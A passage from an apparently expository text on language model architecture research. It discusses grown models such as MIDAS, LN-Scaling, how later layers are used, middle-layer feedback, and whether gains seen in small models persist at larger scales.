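The grown models reasoned better at almost the same loss, and Kapl and colleagues connect this with the models' better use of depth. But the model in the LN-Scaling row relied on its later layers even less than the ordinary model did, although the method rescales the states in deeper layers to make those layers more useful. It still beat MIDAS on the simple reasoning tasks, so better use of depth can't be the only reason for these gains, though it may help.

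### From small models to large ones

A small model can disprove a claim that certain connections or training signals must produce a certain pattern. For example, the 24-layer grown models disprove the idea that next-token training always leaves the upper layers with little effect on later tokens. But the size of an effect in a small model is a poor guide to its size in other models.

Model size affects these results in different ways. Myopic training hurt larger Pythia models more, and Cai and colleagues report that the gains from middle-layer feedback persist up to a billion parameters and grow on reasoning tasks. But the advantage of grown models on math word problems shrank with size. After extra training on mathematical text, MIDAS was 5.3 points ahead of ordinary training at 360 million parameters and 0.7 points ahead at 1.7 billion.

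It is also unclear how much feedback would help in deeper models, since none of these has more than about 32 layers. Wang and colleagues expect it to help more, because the top states of a deeper model should contain richer information. It could also help less, because a deeper model has more layers in which to recompute the information it can't read. A developer could test this with fairly little extra training by starting from an existing checkpoint of a larger model, as Wang and colleagues suggest, since their schedule adds feedback only for the last quarter of training.
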